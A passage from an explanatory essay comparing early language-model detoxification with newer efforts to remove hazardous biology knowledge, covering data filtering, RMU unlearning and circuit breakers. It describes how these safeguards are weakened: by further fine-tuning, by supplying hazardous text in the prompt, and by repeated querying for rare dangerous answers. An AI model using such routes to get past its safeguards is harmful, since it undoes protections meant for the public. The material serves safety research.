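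O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between propensities and knowledge. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. It requires no precise information, so a model can put it together from ordinary language. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that never saw them can't easily reconstruct it. This would explain why a clean model might learn to write insults from a few examples but need hundreds of millions of tokens to learn hazardous biology. They present this as a hypothesis, and they tested only one kind of knowledge.

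A model may also need to understand toxicity to avoid it, as the experiment with 4chan posts suggested. A chatbot has less need to know how to make a weapon to refuse to explain it, since the subject is usually clear from the request. This is less true when a request's purpose is hidden, because recognising it may require some of the same expertise.

Researchers could check toxicity scores against the judgement of ordinary readers, who can usually recognise an insult, but few people can tell whether a technical answer is both correct and dangerous. Hazardous information also has no fixed form, because someone can express it in different words, split it across harmless-looking questions or infer it from other facts. A milder rewrite can remove most of the harm from an insult, but a dangerous procedure is just as harmful when it is paraphrased politely.

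Rare failures matter more when a single answer could do great harm. If one reply in 1,000 is insulting, most users will never see an insult. But if dangerous information appears at the same rate, a person who asks for it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. That person would still have to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones, which is hard for a beginner.

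An average benchmark score gives little information about such failures. After RMU, Zephyr-7B answered 31.2% of the biosecurity questions correctly. A model that reliably answered 8% of the questions correctly and picked at random on the rest would get about the same score. Whether that is acceptable depends on which 8% it can answer, whereas a few remaining insults are all roughly equally bad.

### Information in the prompt and other limits

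A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on research paper abstracts. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason about biology. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so the two protections complement each other. However, no combination withstood both further training and information in the prompt.

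How serious this is depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper for the model could also read it without the model's help. But a more capable model might draw conclusions from the paper that the user could not. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit by giving trusted researchers a model connected to a restricted library and everyone else the same model without the library.

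The models' resistance to further training also has limits. The longest training runs in O'Brien and colleagues' tests took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which they acknowledge is not much computation. They think an attacker would find it harder to obtain high-quality hazardous text than computing time. They also added false information about hazardous biology to the training text, hoping to make the models even harder to retrain, but this brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

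Filtering may become more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as the subject to be forgotten. It reports that a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was roughly as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The effect was stronger in larger models, whereas fine-tuning on clean text had removed less toxicity from larger ones. The models tested are still small, and medicine is a much broader subject than weapons.

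Smaller units of text also helped with toxicity labels, and filtering by token can remove a few hazardous passages from a scientific article while keeping the rest. But some hazardous knowledge may be impossible to separate from the rest, however finely the text is filtered. Anthropic raises this problem in describing GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering intended to control who can use a model's dual-use abilities, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. It has not applied GRAM to its Claude models or tested it on a model of the largest size.

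Companies have begun filtering pretraining data, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for a model with published weights that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the pretraining data (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, a co-author of Deep Ignorance, told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues found several other developers who mentioned filtering, but none explained exactly what they had removed or how they had checked the result. In a later post, O'Brien worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and wrote that it is not enough by itself for models with published weights.

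### Influence and resemblance

Some of these parallels reflect direct influence. Łucki and colleagues cite the GPT-2 study of DPO and toxicity when they argue that unlearning obscures knowledge in the same way safety training does. They also cite a 2019 study of gender bias in word representations, which found that methods meant to remove the bias had mostly hidden it. O'Brien and colleagues cite both Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues on how filtering can harm data quality and minority language. One of their co-authors, Tomek Korbak, led the experiments on pretraining with toxicity labels. Chen and colleagues discuss those experiments and reject labels for hazardous text because a model trained with labels still learns the dangerous material.

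The connection between RMU and early detoxification is looser. In reviewing earlier work, Li and colleagues cite Gehman and colleagues only as evidence that models produce toxic text, and trace unlearning to privacy research, which aimed to delete particular people's data. They credit the task vectors of Ilharco and colleagues, among other work, for the idea of changing a model's behaviour by manipulating its internal representations. They also cite a 2021 paper by Ngo and colleagues on filtering harmful text when they discuss removing hazardous information before pretraining.

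Gehman and colleagues questioned whether a model can fully forget its pretraining. They seem to have anticipated the problem with RMU, but not to have influenced its design. The two problems are probably similar because both groups fine-tuned an already trained model and judged it mainly by its output.
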